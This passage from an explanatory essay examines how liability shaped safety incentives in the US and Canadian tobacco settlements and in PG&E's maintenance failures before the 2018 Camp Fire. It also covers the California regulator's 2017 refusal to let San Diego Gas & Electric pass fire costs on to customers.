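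Congress also passed a law in 1965 that required a health warning on every cigarette pack from the following year. The warnings gave the companies evidence that later smokers knew about the danger. A second law, in 1969, strengthened the warning and barred states from imposing their own health-based requirements on cigarette advertising. The Supreme Court ruled in *Cipollone* in 1992 that this ban also blocked lawsuits claiming that advertisements after the 1969 law should have carried more or clearer warnings. The 1965 law did not block such lawsuits, and smokers could still sue over defective design, broken promises, fraud and conspiracy.

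These rules mattered less than the cost of suing, at least until the 1980s. Only eight cases reached trial between 1954 and 1980, and 21 by the end of 1996. Most smokers dropped their suits or lost on preliminary points long before a jury could decide what they had known. The Supreme Court's ruling came only months before the Cipollone family dropped its suit, so it cannot explain the companies' first 38 years of success.

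### How the defence failed

Starting in 1993, whistleblowers released internal documents describing how the companies had manipulated nicotine, suppressed information about health risks and aimed advertising at children. The documents made it harder to argue that smokers had known everything the companies knew.

Smokers' lawyers also became richer and better organized. In March 1994 about 60 law firms joined to bring *Castano*, a class action for some 90 million smokers, and each contributed $100,000. Many had learned the work and earned the money in asbestos litigation. The suit sought treatment and medical monitoring for addiction, so the lawyers did not have to prove what had caused each smoker's disease. An appeals court threw out the class action in 1996 because state laws differed too much for one trial.

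Mississippi's lawsuit, filed in May 1994, was more successful. The state asked the companies to repay what it had spent on medical care for poor smokers. The companies could not argue that the plaintiff had accepted the risk of smoking, or investigate the plaintiff's private life, because the plaintiff was a state. Private law firms worked for a share of the proceeds, so the companies' strategy of exhausting the other side's funds was also much less effective. Most other states had filed similar claims by the summer of 1997. The legal theory was new and no appeals court had endorsed it, but judges in Mississippi and Minnesota allowed the cases to proceed, and the states obtained many more documents.

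Liggett broke with the other companies in March 1997, when it settled with 22 states. It admitted that smoking caused cancer, that nicotine was addictive and that the industry marketed to teenagers. It also agreed to label its packs as addictive, to pay the states 25% of its pretax income for 25 years, and to hand over documents, including its lawyers' notes of joint defence meetings.

Liggett had about 2% of the market and was in serious financial trouble. According to a *Newsweek* article filed with a letter from Alaska's governor, Knowles (1997), Liggett's owner hoped to find a buyer and avoid bankruptcy. The settlement limited how much a buyer could lose by protecting the buyer's other businesses from Liggett's liabilities. Liggett had earlier dropped Project XA partly for fear of lawsuits, but it now had more to gain from helping the plaintiffs. The attorneys general also warned Reynolds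 not to move its food business out of their reach, which would have been similar to the tactics of asbestos companies.

The larger companies then negotiated, and in June 1997 they agreed to pay $368.5bn in return for broad protection from class actions. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *History of Tobacco Product Litigation* lists other terms of the resulting bill, including wide powers for the FDA and penalties of up to $2bn a year if smoking among young people did not fall by 30% in five years and 60% in ten. The penalties would have made the companies' payments depend partly on how much harm they did. Congress had to approve the deal, and the bill failed in 1998.

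### The Master Settlement Agreement

The four largest companies first settled separately with Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota for about $40bn over 25 years. In November 1998 they signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the other 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206bn over the same period. Annual payments continue after that for as long as the companies sell cigarettes.

In return, the states gave up their present and future claims for medical costs, though individual smokers could still sue. The companies agreed to stop targeting young people, advertising on billboards and sponsoring most events under their brand names. They also agreed to close the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, publish millions of internal documents, and pay $1.5bn for a foundation to discourage smoking.

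The settlement payments rise with inflation and fall when the companies sell fewer cigarettes. Engstrom and Rabin report that Americans smoked nearly 25 trillion cigarettes in half a century, or about 25bn packs a year. At that rate, the $246bn from all the settlements, spread over 25 years, comes to about 39 cents a pack, or two cents a cigarette.

States also passed laws to stop companies outside the agreement from undercutting those inside it. Outside companies had to put a similar amount into escrow as security for possible future claims. From 2007, the rate was about 1.9 cents a cigarette before adjustment for inflation.

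A payment of this kind works much like a sales tax. Suppose a company sells 10bn packs a year at $2 each, and each pack costs it $1.50. Suppose also that its sales fall by 4% for each 10% rise in price, which is close to the usual estimate for cigarettes.

| What the company owes | Price per pack | Packs sold | Paid to states | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.00 | 10bn | $0 | $5.0bn |
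| 40 cents a pack | $2.40 | 9.2bn | $3.7bn | $4.6bn |
| 40 cents a pack | $2.45 | 9.1bn | $3.6bn | $5.0bn |
| A fixed $3.7bn | $2.00 | 10bn | $3.7bn | $1.3bn |

If the company adds 40 cents to the price, smokers cover its payment to the states, and the company loses only the profit on the packs it no longer sells. Another five cents makes up for that loss. The company can charge this much because its rivals owe the same amount on every pack. If it instead owed a fixed debt for past harm, raising its price alone would drive customers to rivals, so its shareholders would bear most of the cost.

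The real companies did almost exactly what the third row describes. Philip Morris and Reynolds announced a wholesale price increase of 45 cents a pack on the day they signed the agreement. Smokers, many of them already ill or addicted, therefore paid most of the cost of the industry's past conduct, just as electricity customers can end up paying for a utility's fires.

The states now had a reason to want the companies to stay in business. Over the 20 years to 2019, the states spent only 2.6% of their revenue from the settlement and tobacco taxes on helping people quit smoking or keeping them from starting. Many public health experts consider the agreement a failure for this reason.

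### Less smoking, but not safer cigarettes

Higher prices reduced smoking, particularly among young people, who have less money. About 42% of American adults smoked in the early 1960s, 24% in 1998 and 14% by 2019. The smoking rate fell by about 1.7% annually before the agreement and 2.6% annually after it.

The agreement accounts for only part of the faster decline. Federal and state cigarette taxes also rose sharply, and many more places banned smoking indoors. Engstrom and Rabin describe both policies as very successful. The foundation that the settlement created claims that its advertising kept 2.5 million young people from smoking between 2015 and 2018, but this figure is the foundation's own estimate.

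Fewer people smoking is a gain in safety, and strict liability theory predicts it, because a price that includes some of the cost of the harm discourages a dangerous activity. The companies did not have to make cigarettes less harmful to achieve it. The agreement did not regulate how they made cigarettes, and they owe the same payment on each pack however toxic it is. The agreement's definition of a cigarette includes products that heat tobacco without burning it, so the payment on a pack of Premier would have been the same as on a pack of an ordinary brand.

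An example from the legal scholars Hanson and Logue, cited by Guardino and Daynard, shows how a flat charge per pack can fail to encourage safer cigarettes. Suppose a pack causes $2 of future health costs, and the company could prevent all of them by spending $1.50 more on each pack. A company that had to pay the full $2 would make the change and save 50 cents. A company that owed a flat 40 cents either way would lose $1.50 by making the change, unless smokers were willing to pay more for the safer version.

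The main changes to ordinary cigarettes after 1998 came from regulation. New York required cigarettes to be self-extinguishing from 2004, despite the companies' resistance. Other states followed, and the companies then made them for the whole country. In 2009 Congress gave the FDA the power over cigarettes that the 1997 deal would have given it. Congress also banned most flavours and descriptions such as "light".

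Companies kept working on alternatives to cigarettes. Philip Morris International began selling its heated tobacco product IQOS in 2014, first in Japan and Italy. Liability probably does not explain the investment. Few smokers sued in either country, and the company had good commercial reasons to invest, since cigarette sales were falling and electronic cigarettes were becoming popular.

### Smokers' own lawsuits after 1998

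Individual smokers slowly began to win more often. In 1996 a Florida jury awarded Grady Carter $750,000, the first verdict that a cigarette company paid, according to the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services. He received $1.1m with interest in 2001. By January 2007 the companies had paid judgments in only six individual cases. Some awards were much larger, such as $79.5m in punitive damages to the family of Jesse Williams in Oregon, but an appeals court noted that this was about two and a half weeks' profit for Philip Morris.

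The largest threat came from *Engle*, a class action by smokers in Florida. In 2000 a jury awarded them about $145bn in punitive damages. Florida's supreme court threw out the award in 2006 and ended the class action, but allowed members to sue separately and rely on the jury's findings that cigarettes were addictive and caused disease, and that the companies had hidden the danger. About 8,000 people did. The shared findings removed much of the expense that had defeated Pritchard and the Cipollones. By July 2019 smokers had won 102 of 258 trials and lost 102, and the other 54 had ended in mistrials.

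Cigarette makers had paid more than $800m in these Florida cases by October 2018, which equals only about one month of the average payments under their settlements with the states.

### The Canadian settlement

Canada's largest tobacco case began as a pair of class actions by smokers in Quebec in 1998. In 2019 the province's appeals court ordered three companies to pay C$6.8bn, according to JURIST's *Tobacco companies proposes $32.5B settlement for Canada smoking risk cases* (2024). The companies were Imperial Tobacco Canada, owned by British American Tobacco; Rothmans, Benson & Hedges, owned by Philip Morris International; and JTI-Macdonald, owned by Japan Tobacco. All three sought creditor protection, which halted every lawsuit against them while they continued to sell cigarettes.

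Six years later, on March 6, 2025, an Ontario court approved a settlement of C$32.5bn, which the creditors had accepted unanimously (The Canadian Press' *Ontario court approves historic $32.5B tobacco settlement* (2025)). The provinces and territories will receive about C$24bn over two decades, according to Canadian Lawyer. The Quebec smokers and their families will receive just over C$4bn, about 60% of the 2019 award before interest. Another C$2.5bn will go to smokers elsewhere in Canada, and more than C$1bn to a foundation for research on tobacco-related diseases.

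Payments began at the end of August 2025, as Davies' *Historic Tobacco Industry CCAA Plans Implemented* reports. The companies owed C$12bn upfront and pay the rest from a share of their profits over 20 years, according to Tobacco Reporter's *U.S. Judge Grants Recognition to $23B Canadian Tobacco Settlement*. They could cover the upfront payment largely with cash they had built up while the lawsuits were on hold, and RBH kept C$750m that would otherwise have gone toward that payment.

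In theory, a company finds it harder to pass a payment on to customers when the payment is a share of its profits than when it is a charge on each pack. The price that earns the most profit is still the best price when the company has to give up part of that profit. Shareholders should therefore bear more of the cost than they did in the United States. It is too early to know whether this has happened, because the companies could raise prices together to rebuild their income.

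The parent companies appear to have lost much less than Manville's shareholders did. They kept their Canadian businesses, although RBH must operate under restrictions until it has paid. The day after the court approved the settlement, British American Tobacco said the deal would not affect its financial forecast, according to Claims Journal's *Canada Court Approves $23B Settlement to End Big Tobacco Lawsuits* (2025). As in the United States, the payments to governments depend on people continuing to buy cigarettes, in this case Canadians.

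## PG&E before the Camp Fire

Cigarette makers recovered most of what they paid the American states by raising their prices. PG&E, which supplies electricity and gas to much of northern and central California, had no competitor to undercut it but needed a regulator's permission to charge more. It also faced a stricter liability rule than the cigarette makers, because California courts made it pay for property its power lines burned even if it had done nothing wrong. In November 2018 one of its lines started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The state fire agency's final count was 85 deaths and 18,804 buildings destroyed, according to UPI (2019).

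### Liability without fault

The California constitution entitles owners to compensation when someone takes or damages their property for a public use. If an owner has to sue for the money afterwards, the claim is called inverse condemnation. The owner doesn't have to prove negligence, or even that anyone could have foreseen the damage, only that a public facility, as deliberately designed and built, physically caused it.

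In *Memorandum Decision on Inverse Condemnation*, Montali (2019), the judge in PG&E's bankruptcy, traced the use of this rule against private companies to an 1894 case about an electric railway. PG&E had asked him to rule that inverse condemnation did not apply to it, but two appeals court decisions went against that position. In *Barham* (1999), a Southern California Edison line broke in high winds and started a fire that damaged the plaintiffs' home. The court saw no significant difference, for this purpose, between a government-run utility and an investor-owned one. In *Pacific Bell* (2012), a large bird touched another Edison line, and the accident damaged several telephone cables. The court reasoned that Edison, unlike most private companies, had a state-granted monopoly.

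The usual justification for the rule is that everyone who benefits from a public service should share the cost of the damage it does. If a power line serving a million customers burns down $5m worth of houses, each customer can pay $5, and the homeowners don't bear the loss alone. PG&E argued that this reasoning fails when a regulator will not let the utility raise its rates. Montali replied that the two decisions rested on public use, not on spreading costs. But the court in *Pacific Bell* had considered PG&E's argument. Edison objected in that case that it could not raise its rates without permission, and the court answered that Edison had produced no evidence that the regulator would refuse.

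Inverse condemnation covers damage to property and the owner's legal fees. It does not cover deaths or injuries, so the families of people who die in a fire have to rely on other claims, such as negligence.

### What PG&E could expect to pay

PG&E therefore faced uncapped strict liability for burned property, but its shareholders could expect to pay much less than the full damage. Their main protection was that the California Public Utilities Commission lets a utility charge customers for fire damages if the utility acted as a "prudent manager". Montali thought this test virtually guaranteed that a prudent company would recover its costs, and noted that PG&E could not name a case in which the commission had turned down such a company. Utilities could also hope for leniency on costs that the courts had imposed without finding fault, until the commission refused in November 2017 to let San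 Diego Gas & Electric recover the cost of fires from 2007.

Suppose a fire does $1bn of damage. The owners of the burned property receive $1bn whether or not the utility was prudent. If the commission finds that it was, customers reimburse the utility; otherwise, shareholders bear the loss. For shareholders, this is much closer to negligence than to strict liability, with the commission in place of the court. Like a court, the commission can judge only the precautions it can observe, and it can read a maintenance manual far more easily than it can inspect the hardware on thousands of towers.

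Insurance further protected shareholders. PG&E had roughly $840m of liability insurance for the October 2017 fires and $1.4bn for the Camp Fire. That was enough for one bad fire of the kind it had experienced before, but less than a tenth of the roughly $30bn it eventually faced.

Regulation also affected which kinds of safety spending were profitable. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) sets the rates for high-voltage transmission lines. According to the Butte County district attorney, who prosecuted PG&E over the Camp Fire, the company could charge customers for replacing equipment and earn a profit on the investment. Inspections and repairs came out of a separate expense budget, and any money PG&E saved there could become profit. The district attorney's report is attached to a consumer group's filing, *Comments of The Utility Reform Network on the Request for Safety Certification*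 (Long, 2020).

In the prosecutors' example, PG&E could repair a part for $1,000 or replace it for $10,000. If it replaced the part, customers would pay $10,500, and the company would keep the $1,000 it had not spent on the repair. This gave PG&E a reason to replace old towers but also to spend little on inspecting them. FERC's approval did not oblige PG&E to do the work. Prosecutors found that the company listed projects to justify higher rates and later left some unfunded.

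### San Bruno, the Butte Fire and October 2017

In September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, and killed eight people. In 2015 the state commission imposed penalties of $1.6bn, much of it for pipeline improvements that shareholders had to fund. The next year a federal jury convicted PG&E of felonies connected with its inspections and record keeping. The maximum criminal fine was only $3m, but the company also went on probation under federal judge William Alsup.

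The San Bruno explosion was a clear warning to PG&E about poor inspection, and it led to a $1.6bn penalty. Because the penalty was for breaking safety rules, PG&E could not recover it from customers. The penalty gave the company a reason to improve its gas pipelines, but little indication of how much a wildfire would cost its shareholders.

The Butte Fire of September 2015 was a better guide. A tree touched a PG&E line in the hills south-east of Sacramento, and the fire killed two people and destroyed hundreds of homes. PG&E put its losses at about $1.1bn and expected its insurers to cover most of that. In 2017 a trial court held that inverse condemnation applied. According to T&D World, a California court later ruled out punitive damages because the plaintiffs could not establish malice in how PG&E managed its fire risk. The ruling spared shareholders a loss that insurance would probably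 not have covered, and they ended up paying fairly little for the fire.

The fires of October 2017 were far larger. The state fire agency attributed 12 of them to power lines, conductors and failed poles, and specifically cited trees falling on the lines. PG&E blamed an unprecedented combination of weather, including a long drought, a wet winter that spurred new vegetation, a record-hot summer and very high winds. It nonetheless started a new safety programme in 2018, with more weather stations, wider clearances around lines in dangerous areas and a plan to cut power in extreme conditions. The company stopped paying dividends in December 2017.

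These measures came only after a disaster, and they concentrated on trees and weather, while the next fire began with a piece of metal.

### Spending and dividends

PG&E's annual capital spending on its transmission lines rose from about $406m in 2007 to more than $1.1bn in 2015 and 2016. In testimony to FERC, its executives said the money went to equipment that was deteriorating or had reached the end of its useful life. But prosecutors found that PG&E chose projects mainly by how often a line failed and how many customers lost power, and did not spend the money on its oldest and most deteriorated equipment.

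The company also said that each year it inspected every overhead line and pruned or removed about 1.4 million trees. After the governor declared a drought emergency in 2014, it added patrols and removed hundreds of thousands of dead or dying trees. This was a substantial safety investment made before the large fires, but it was partly a response to a state order, so it cannot be attributed entirely to liability. Butte County's prosecutors had dealt with earlier violations in which PG&E failed to clear vegetation and started fires.

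Critics of PG&E, including San Jose mayor Sam Liccardo, said the company had distributed $7bn to shareholders over a decade while underinvesting in maintenance and safety, Courthouse News reported in *Bankruptcy Judge Widens PG&E Liability for Wildfires*. In 2020, Judge Alsup wrote that PG&E had "cheated on maintenance of its grid" to increase dividends, bonuses and political contributions.

Dividends averaging $700m a year do not prove either claim, because utilities usually pay steady dividends to meet investors' expectations, and PG&E was spending more on transmission lines at the same time. Changes in the expense budget are better evidence. In an August 2016 email, a finance manager referred to "the Expense reduction pressures being pushed down on Transmission Operations for 2017". An October 2015 email suggested that the company would be unable to repair any severely deteriorated towers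 that year.

### Fewer and faster inspections

The line that started the Camp Fire ran from Caribou, in the mountains of the Feather River Canyon, to Palermo in the valley below. The Great Western Power Company built the mountain section between 1919 and 1921. PG&E acquired it in 1930 and later cut back its inspections of the line twice.

| Policy from | Routine checks on the Caribou–Palermo line | Climbing the towers |
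|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Three patrols a year, two of them by air | 5% of towers a year, or each tower once in 20 years |
| 1995 | One ground and one air inspection every two years | Only if a specific problem triggered it |
| 2005 | A detailed inspection every five years and a patrol in the other years | Only if a specific problem triggered it |

Even the 1987 policy was modest. A 2003 survey of 104 utilities worldwide found that 63% used climbing inspections, on average every 4.2 years. PG&E's consultants cited the survey in a 2010 report to the company.

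Patrols also became faster. Helicopter records and a handwritten note from 2001 allow an estimate of how long an inspector had to look at each structure.

| Year | Structures patrolled | Flight time | Seconds per structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | about 430 | 10 hours | 84 |
| 2011 | about 430 | 3.2 hours | 27 |
| 2013 | 990 | 7.6 hours | 28 |
| 2015 | 1,430 | 6.1 hours | 15 |
| 2016 | 1,050 | 6.8 hours | 23 |
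| 2017 | 813 | 4.9 hours | 22 |
| 2018 | 1,708 | 5.7 hours | 12 |

The flights from 2013 on covered several lines, and the times include travel between them, so the inspectors had even less time than the last column shows. A retired employee who had helped write the inspection policy called these flights "fly bys". One retired inspector admitted that he was only checking that the structures were still standing.

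He may have been more careful than some of his colleagues. Five towers on the line collapsed in December 2012, and PG&E replaced them and a damaged sixth tower with temporary wooden poles. Inspectors still recorded inspecting the missing towers in 2013, 2014 and 2015.

Much of the pressure came from PG&E's budgeting. Its finance department allotted a fixed time to inspect each structure, whether the inspector could drive up to it or had to hike along a canyon. A former employee who helped set these times told investigators that he knew nothing about inspections and had simply divided up the available money. Supervisors' bonuses depended partly on keeping to the budget. In 2014 the detailed inspection of the Caribou–Palermo line was allotted 89.5 hours and took 121. A secretary then moved hours to other projects until the recorded total was 91.

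In 2005, PG&E stopped training inspectors directly and left the training to their supervisors. Every inspector who had worked on the line since then said he had received no formal training in how to inspect it.

The company's manual showed none of this. A consulting firm that reviewed the manual in 2012 found it comprehensive and well written, but did not check whether anyone followed it. Prosecutors concluded that the sections on inspecting overhead lines were "simply a façade" to satisfy regulators. That is the prosecutors' judgment, but it fits the incentives of a prudence test, under which a good manual can protect a utility and costs much less than climbing its towers to inspect them.

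### How PG&E ranked its repairs

In 2007 an employee asked for $800,000 to start replacing ten towers on the mountain section of the line. He described the section as dilapidated and wrote that its failure was imminent. Managers approved $200,000 after he rewrote the request in milder terms. By 2009 the project manager had spent almost $800,000 on engineering studies and an access road. PG&E cancelled the work that year because it fell below the cut-off for funding. The project manager protested that the company might end up picking fallen towers out of the canyon. Both men later told investigators they had exaggerated to get the money.

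From 2014, PG&E ranked projects with a scoring system called Risk Informed Budget Allocation, which gave each project between 1 and 10,000 points for each of safety, the environment and reliability of supply. One proposal was to build permanent towers to replace the temporary poles put up after five towers had collapsed. The scorers thought the poles would probably fail within a year, but they gave the proposal only 180 of a possible 30,000 points, with 178 for reliability and the minimum of 1 each for safety and the environment.

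A member of the scoring team explained in an email that the poles would probably fall in heavy rain, when "no wildfires are possible". California was in a severe drought at the time, and PG&E's own records listed wind as one of the main causes of structural failure. The safety score was low because the area was remote. A manager who took part in the scoring said the question had been whether a structure might "fall down and hit somebody". But fire can spread from an uninhabited canyon, and Paradise was about seven miles from where the Camp Fire started.

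The scores were easy to manipulate as well. By then the cancelled 2007 project had been reduced to replacing some insulators, and it scored 581. Prosecutors concluded that PG&E wanted the work done so it could charge the money it had already wasted to the capital budget. An employee had given that reason in emails, but he told investigators that he had been lying to get the work done faster.

This scoring is the best available evidence of how PG&E's managers saw the risk before the Camp Fire. A planner who gives a wildfire almost no weight will not spend money to prevent one, however much it would cost the company. The scores from 2014 predate the Butte Fire, so they do not show what managers thought after it. But PG&E had known that this line could start fires since 2008, when a connector failed on one of the line's towers and started a fire that burned about five acres of forest. PG&E did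 not send anyone up the other towers with similar connectors. In 2009 an inspector listed 85 towers for new connectors, and PG&E took almost seven years to install them.

### The hook on tower 27/222

Each insulator on the old towers hung from a C-shaped hook, 15/16 of an inch thick, that passed through a hole in a steel arm. As the wind rocked the insulators, the edge of the hole wore a groove into the hook and the hook enlarged the hole. One hook on tower 27/222 had been in use for about 97 years, and its groove was 14/16 of an inch deep. Early on November 8, 2018, the remaining sliver broke under a load of about 143 pounds. The live cable the hook had supported swung against the tower, and the electric arc melted aluminium and steel, which fell onto dry brush. PG&E's control centre recorded an interruption on the line at 6:15. The fire reached Paradise at 7:44.

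PG&E knew about this kind of wear. In 1987 its laboratory examined a worn hook and hole from a tower in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the company sent photographs to its inspectors and told them to look for similar wear. Someone at PG&E had also bolted new plates onto the arms of tower 27/222 because the original holes were badly worn, but the company could not find a record of who did this or when. ABC10's *PG&E knew old power line parts had ‘severe wear’* reports that the company also found severely worn parts from an old Bay Area line months before the fire.

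The inspectors said that nobody could have judged the wear from a passing helicopter, and PG&E's manual advised viewing such hardware from close up. The utilities commission's investigators reached the same conclusion. PG&E had not climbed the tower since at least 2001, and replacing the hook in time could have prevented the fire (Claims Journal, 2019). The investigators also found that PG&E had broken its own policy, which required climbing inspections on towers with recurring problems, according to NBC Bay Area. They cited the company for violating a dozen state safety rules, according to a news report on Consumer Watchdog's website.

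PG&E had plenty of occasions to climb the line's towers and inspect them. In the first seven weeks of 2017 alone, storms interrupted the line at least nine times and equipment failed at least six times. In June 2018 a supervisor finally ordered crews to climb every tower on the line, though PG&E could not explain who had asked for this or why. By autumn the crews had climbed about 80 towers, most of them on the lower section. Later inspections found defects on some of those towers that the climbers had missed.

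PG&E could also have switched off the power. In the days before the fire, it warned customers in several counties, including Butte, that it might do so, then decided that the weather did not meet its criteria. Cutting power to those customers would not have prevented the Camp Fire, because the policy then covered transmission lines only up to 70 kilovolts and the Caribou–Palermo line carried 115. That limit matters more than the decision not to shut off the power. PG&E had developed this precaution after the 2017 fires, but it left out the highest-voltage lines even where they were a century old and ran through a windy canyon.

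### Was this one neglected line?

Exponent, an engineering firm, compared the Caribou–Palermo line with other lines in mountainous areas at high risk of fire. Inspections after the Camp Fire found more urgent defects per tower on this line than on any of the others. Exponent thought the line's design, its age and long periods of high wind probably all contributed.

But the inspectors had done no better on the other lines. From 2001 until the fire, no line in the comparison had an urgent report of worn hooks or similar hardware. After the fire, closer inspections found thousands of defects across PG&E's system that earlier ones had missed. The other lines were only slightly better maintained, and had been luckier with their weather and hardware.

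In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire. The state's count of 85 deaths includes one that prosecutors did not attribute directly to the fire. By pleading guilty to manslaughter, PG&E admitted criminal negligence, which requires conduct so careless that it amounts to disregard for human life. PG&E was fined the maximum of $3.5m and paid another $500,000 toward the cost of the investigation, according to One News Page's *Profits over safety*.

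Prosecutors lacked the evidence to charge any executives. They often could not find out who had made a decision or why. PG&E's tower division looked after the towers, its line division looked after the cables, and each seems to have assumed that the other was responsible for the hooks. If nobody in a company is responsible for a part, the threat of liability for the company may not lead anyone to check it.

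The prosecutors' report presents one side of the case, and outsiders cannot fully check it. ABC10 reported that the grand jury's records remained under seal because of a lawsuit that PG&E funded. But PG&E pleaded guilty to every charge, and the commission's investigators separately found the same failure to climb the tower.

### PG&E's case against strict liability

PG&E argued in 2018 that inverse condemnation was unfair because a utility could follow every inspection and safety rule and still have to pay. It said this liability weakened utilities' finances, discouraged investment and could make it harder to borrow for their operations. Without inverse condemnation, people harmed by a fire could still sue for negligence, and the commission could still deny cost recovery to a utility that had behaved badly.

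A second fire on the morning of the Camp Fire illustrates PG&E's complaint. About two and a half miles west of the broken hook, a pine tree fell onto a smaller PG&E line and started a blaze that the main fire soon overran. A tree specialist working for the state fire agency found that the tree was diseased inside and that PG&E's tree inspectors probably could not have seen the disease. If that fire alone had burned down a house, PG&E would have owed the full cost even though its inspectors had done their job.

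The rule still gives utilities a reason to take precautions, because a utility that prevents a fire avoids the whole bill. PG&E's complaint is about the fires that happen despite precautions, and cost recovery was supposed to deal with those.

The claim about investment is stronger. Lenders charge more to a company that might owe billions for an accident it could not have prevented, and an electricity network needs a lot of borrowed money. But a shortage of capital does not explain the Camp Fire, since PG&E's capital spending on transmission had almost tripled while its inspections became less thorough.

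Strict liability also made little difference to whether PG&E was liable for the Camp Fire. The company admitted criminal negligence, so the victims could have won under an ordinary negligence rule, although they would have had to prove their case.

### Would climbing the towers have paid?

Cost recovery and insurance reduced what PG&E's shareholders could expect to lose, but probably not by enough to make the inspections a bad investment. Suppose climbing every tower on the line often enough to catch a worn hook cost $1m a year and removed a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a $10bn fire. The inspections would be worth $10m a year to PG&E if it expected to pay for the whole fire, and $2m, still twice their cost, if it expected to pass 80% of the bill on to customers and insurers.

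If managers instead put the annual chance of such a fire at 1 in 100,000, the inspections were worth only $100,000 a year to PG&E even if it had to pay for everything. The answer therefore depends much more on how likely they thought a fire was than on who would pay for it. The scores from 2014 suggest they thought it very unlikely. Neglecting inspections made it harder to correct this underestimate, because the company did not know the condition of its hooks.

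That differs from the asbestos case, where Johns-Manville's managers knew that their factories were making workers ill and had good reason to expect few claims. PG&E's managers knew that they would face claims after a large fire, but underestimated the chance of one starting on this line. But a company that expected to pay the full cost of a fire would have had a stronger reason to find out how likely one was, and the Butte Fire, the first large warning, had cost PG&E's shareholders little.

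### The bankruptcy

Like Manville in 1982, PG&E filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on January 29, 2019. It faced potential liability of about $30bn for the fires of 2017 and 2018. The Camp Fire had added to billions of dollars in claims from 2017 (Utility Dive).

In November 2019, while the parties were still negotiating how much PG&E owed, Montali ruled that inverse condemnation applied. A lawyer for the victims said the ruling would barely affect the total because the point had never been in serious doubt. PG&E had already agreed to pay insurers $11bn to settle their claims for what they had paid homeowners. In December it agreed to pay individual victims $13.5bn through a trust, half in cash and half in PG&E shares. It left bankruptcy in July 2020.

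The victims therefore became part-owners of PG&E, and what they received depended partly on its share price. The insurers received their $11bn in cash. PG&E's previous shareholders kept a larger stake than Manville's had. The victims' trust could not pay every claim in full, so it first paid 30% of the value of each approved claim. It had raised the rate to more than 60% by 2024.

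## California utilities after the regulator refused to pass on fire costs in 2017

On November 30, 2017, about eleven months before the Camp Fire, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric charge its customers $379m for fires that the company's equipment had started ten years earlier. Before the ruling, PG&E's shareholders could expect insurers and customers to pay for most of the damage from a wildfire. The courts' rule of strict liability for burned property stayed the same, but shareholders could now expect to pay a larger share. The ruling therefore offers a rare chance to see whether a change in expected cost, with no change in legal liability, affects how much care a company takes.

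### The San Diego decision

In October 2007 strong, dry winds drove more than a dozen fires across Southern California. State investigators traced three of them, the Witch, Guejito and Rice fires, to San Diego Gas & Electric's equipment. More than 2,500 lawsuits followed, and the company's settlements and legal fees came to $2.4bn.

The company's shareholders did not bear most of this cost. According to CPUC's *Decision Denying Application* (2017), insurers covered $1.1bn, and the cable company Cox Communications and three contractors paid $824m. Another part went into transmission rates overseen by FERC, the federal regulator. The company offered to absorb $42m and asked to collect the remaining $379m from customers, which would have cost a typical household $1.67 a month for six years.

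To recover the money, the company had to prove that it had managed its equipment prudently, given what it knew or should have known at the time. The CPUC considered each fire separately and found against the company on all three.

The Witch Fire started under a 14-mile line in remote country, on a day when forecasters had warned of high fire danger. The line short-circuited three times in three and a half hours, and each time automatic switches turned the power back on. Hot particles then set fire to the grass below. The company cut the power only after a fourth fault, six and a half hours after the first and more than two hours after its control room had learned of the fire. Before the Guejito Fire, its inspectors had failed for six years to notice that a power line hung more than three feet too close to a Cox cable. Before the Rice Fire, the company had left a fast-growing tree untrimmed,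 although its contractor had recommended in July that it do the work within three months.

San Diego Gas & Electric objected that cutting the power when it learned of the Witch Fire would not have prevented a fire that was already burning. CPUC's *Order Denying Rehearing of Decision (D.) 17-11-033* (2018) rejected this argument because the prudence test concerned how the company had behaved, not whether better behaviour would have prevented the fire. This makes the test tougher than ordinary negligence, which can excuse a careless defendant if the accident would have happened anyway. A utility that failed the test could have to pay all the fire costs its insurance did not cover.

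FERC had reached the opposite conclusion about the same fires. A senior executive at the company complained that federal regulators had found it "acted reasonably" and had approved their portion of the costs, according to Fox Business' *San Diego utility can't pass 2007 fire costs onto customers*. The CPUC replied that FERC had not held a dedicated review and that FERC presumes a utility's costs are prudent unless someone challenges them. In California, the utility has to prove that its costs were prudent. Who pays for a fire can therefore depend on who has the burden of proof, even when both regulators ask whether the company was prudent.

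### Why the other utilities took notice

The Press Democrat reported that PG&E and Southern California Edison both supported the request, which the commissioners rejected 5-0. The two companies had asked to join the case on September 11, 2017, three weeks after the CPUC's judges circulated a draft that would deny the money. After the vote, they challenged the ruling in their *Application for Rehearing of Decision 17-11-033*.

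The utilities argued that inverse condemnation exists to spread costs, so the CPUC had to let them pass those costs on. The CPUC answered that state law allowed it to approve only just and reasonable charges. It said courts had assumed that utilities could recover their costs, but that assumptions "are not legal requirements." San Diego Gas & Electric then unsuccessfully asked a state appeals court to annul the CPUC's decision (*San Diego Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission*).

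PG&E's request to join the case shows that at least its lawyers saw the danger to shareholders about a month before the fires of October 2017 and more than a year before the Camp Fire.

The ruling's effect on utilities' expectations is harder to judge. Malloy (2023), in *Essays in Public Economics*, treats it as the end of a period, beginning in 1999, when utilities could expect customers to pay whatever insurance did not. But the ruling was the first test of that expectation, because the 2007 fires were the first in that period to cost a utility more than its insurance covered. In 2012 the CPUC had also refused to open a type of account that normally lets a utility expect to recover its costs from customers. Some managers probably already thought that the regulator might refuse to pass on the fire costs.

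If a utility has $1.4bn of insurance and an 80% chance of recovering the rest of its fire costs from customers, its shareholders would expect to lose about $1.7bn from a hypothetical $10bn fire. If a ruling reduces that chance to 20%, they would expect to lose about $6.9bn. The ruling quadruples their financial incentive to prevent such a fire, even though the damages owed to victims stay the same.

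### Power shutoffs before and after the ruling

Malloy studied one precaution, the public safety power shutoff, in which a utility cuts power to part of its network when dry, windy weather makes a fire likely. A line without power cannot start a fire, so a shutoff is more reliable than trimming trees, but it also leaves people without electricity.

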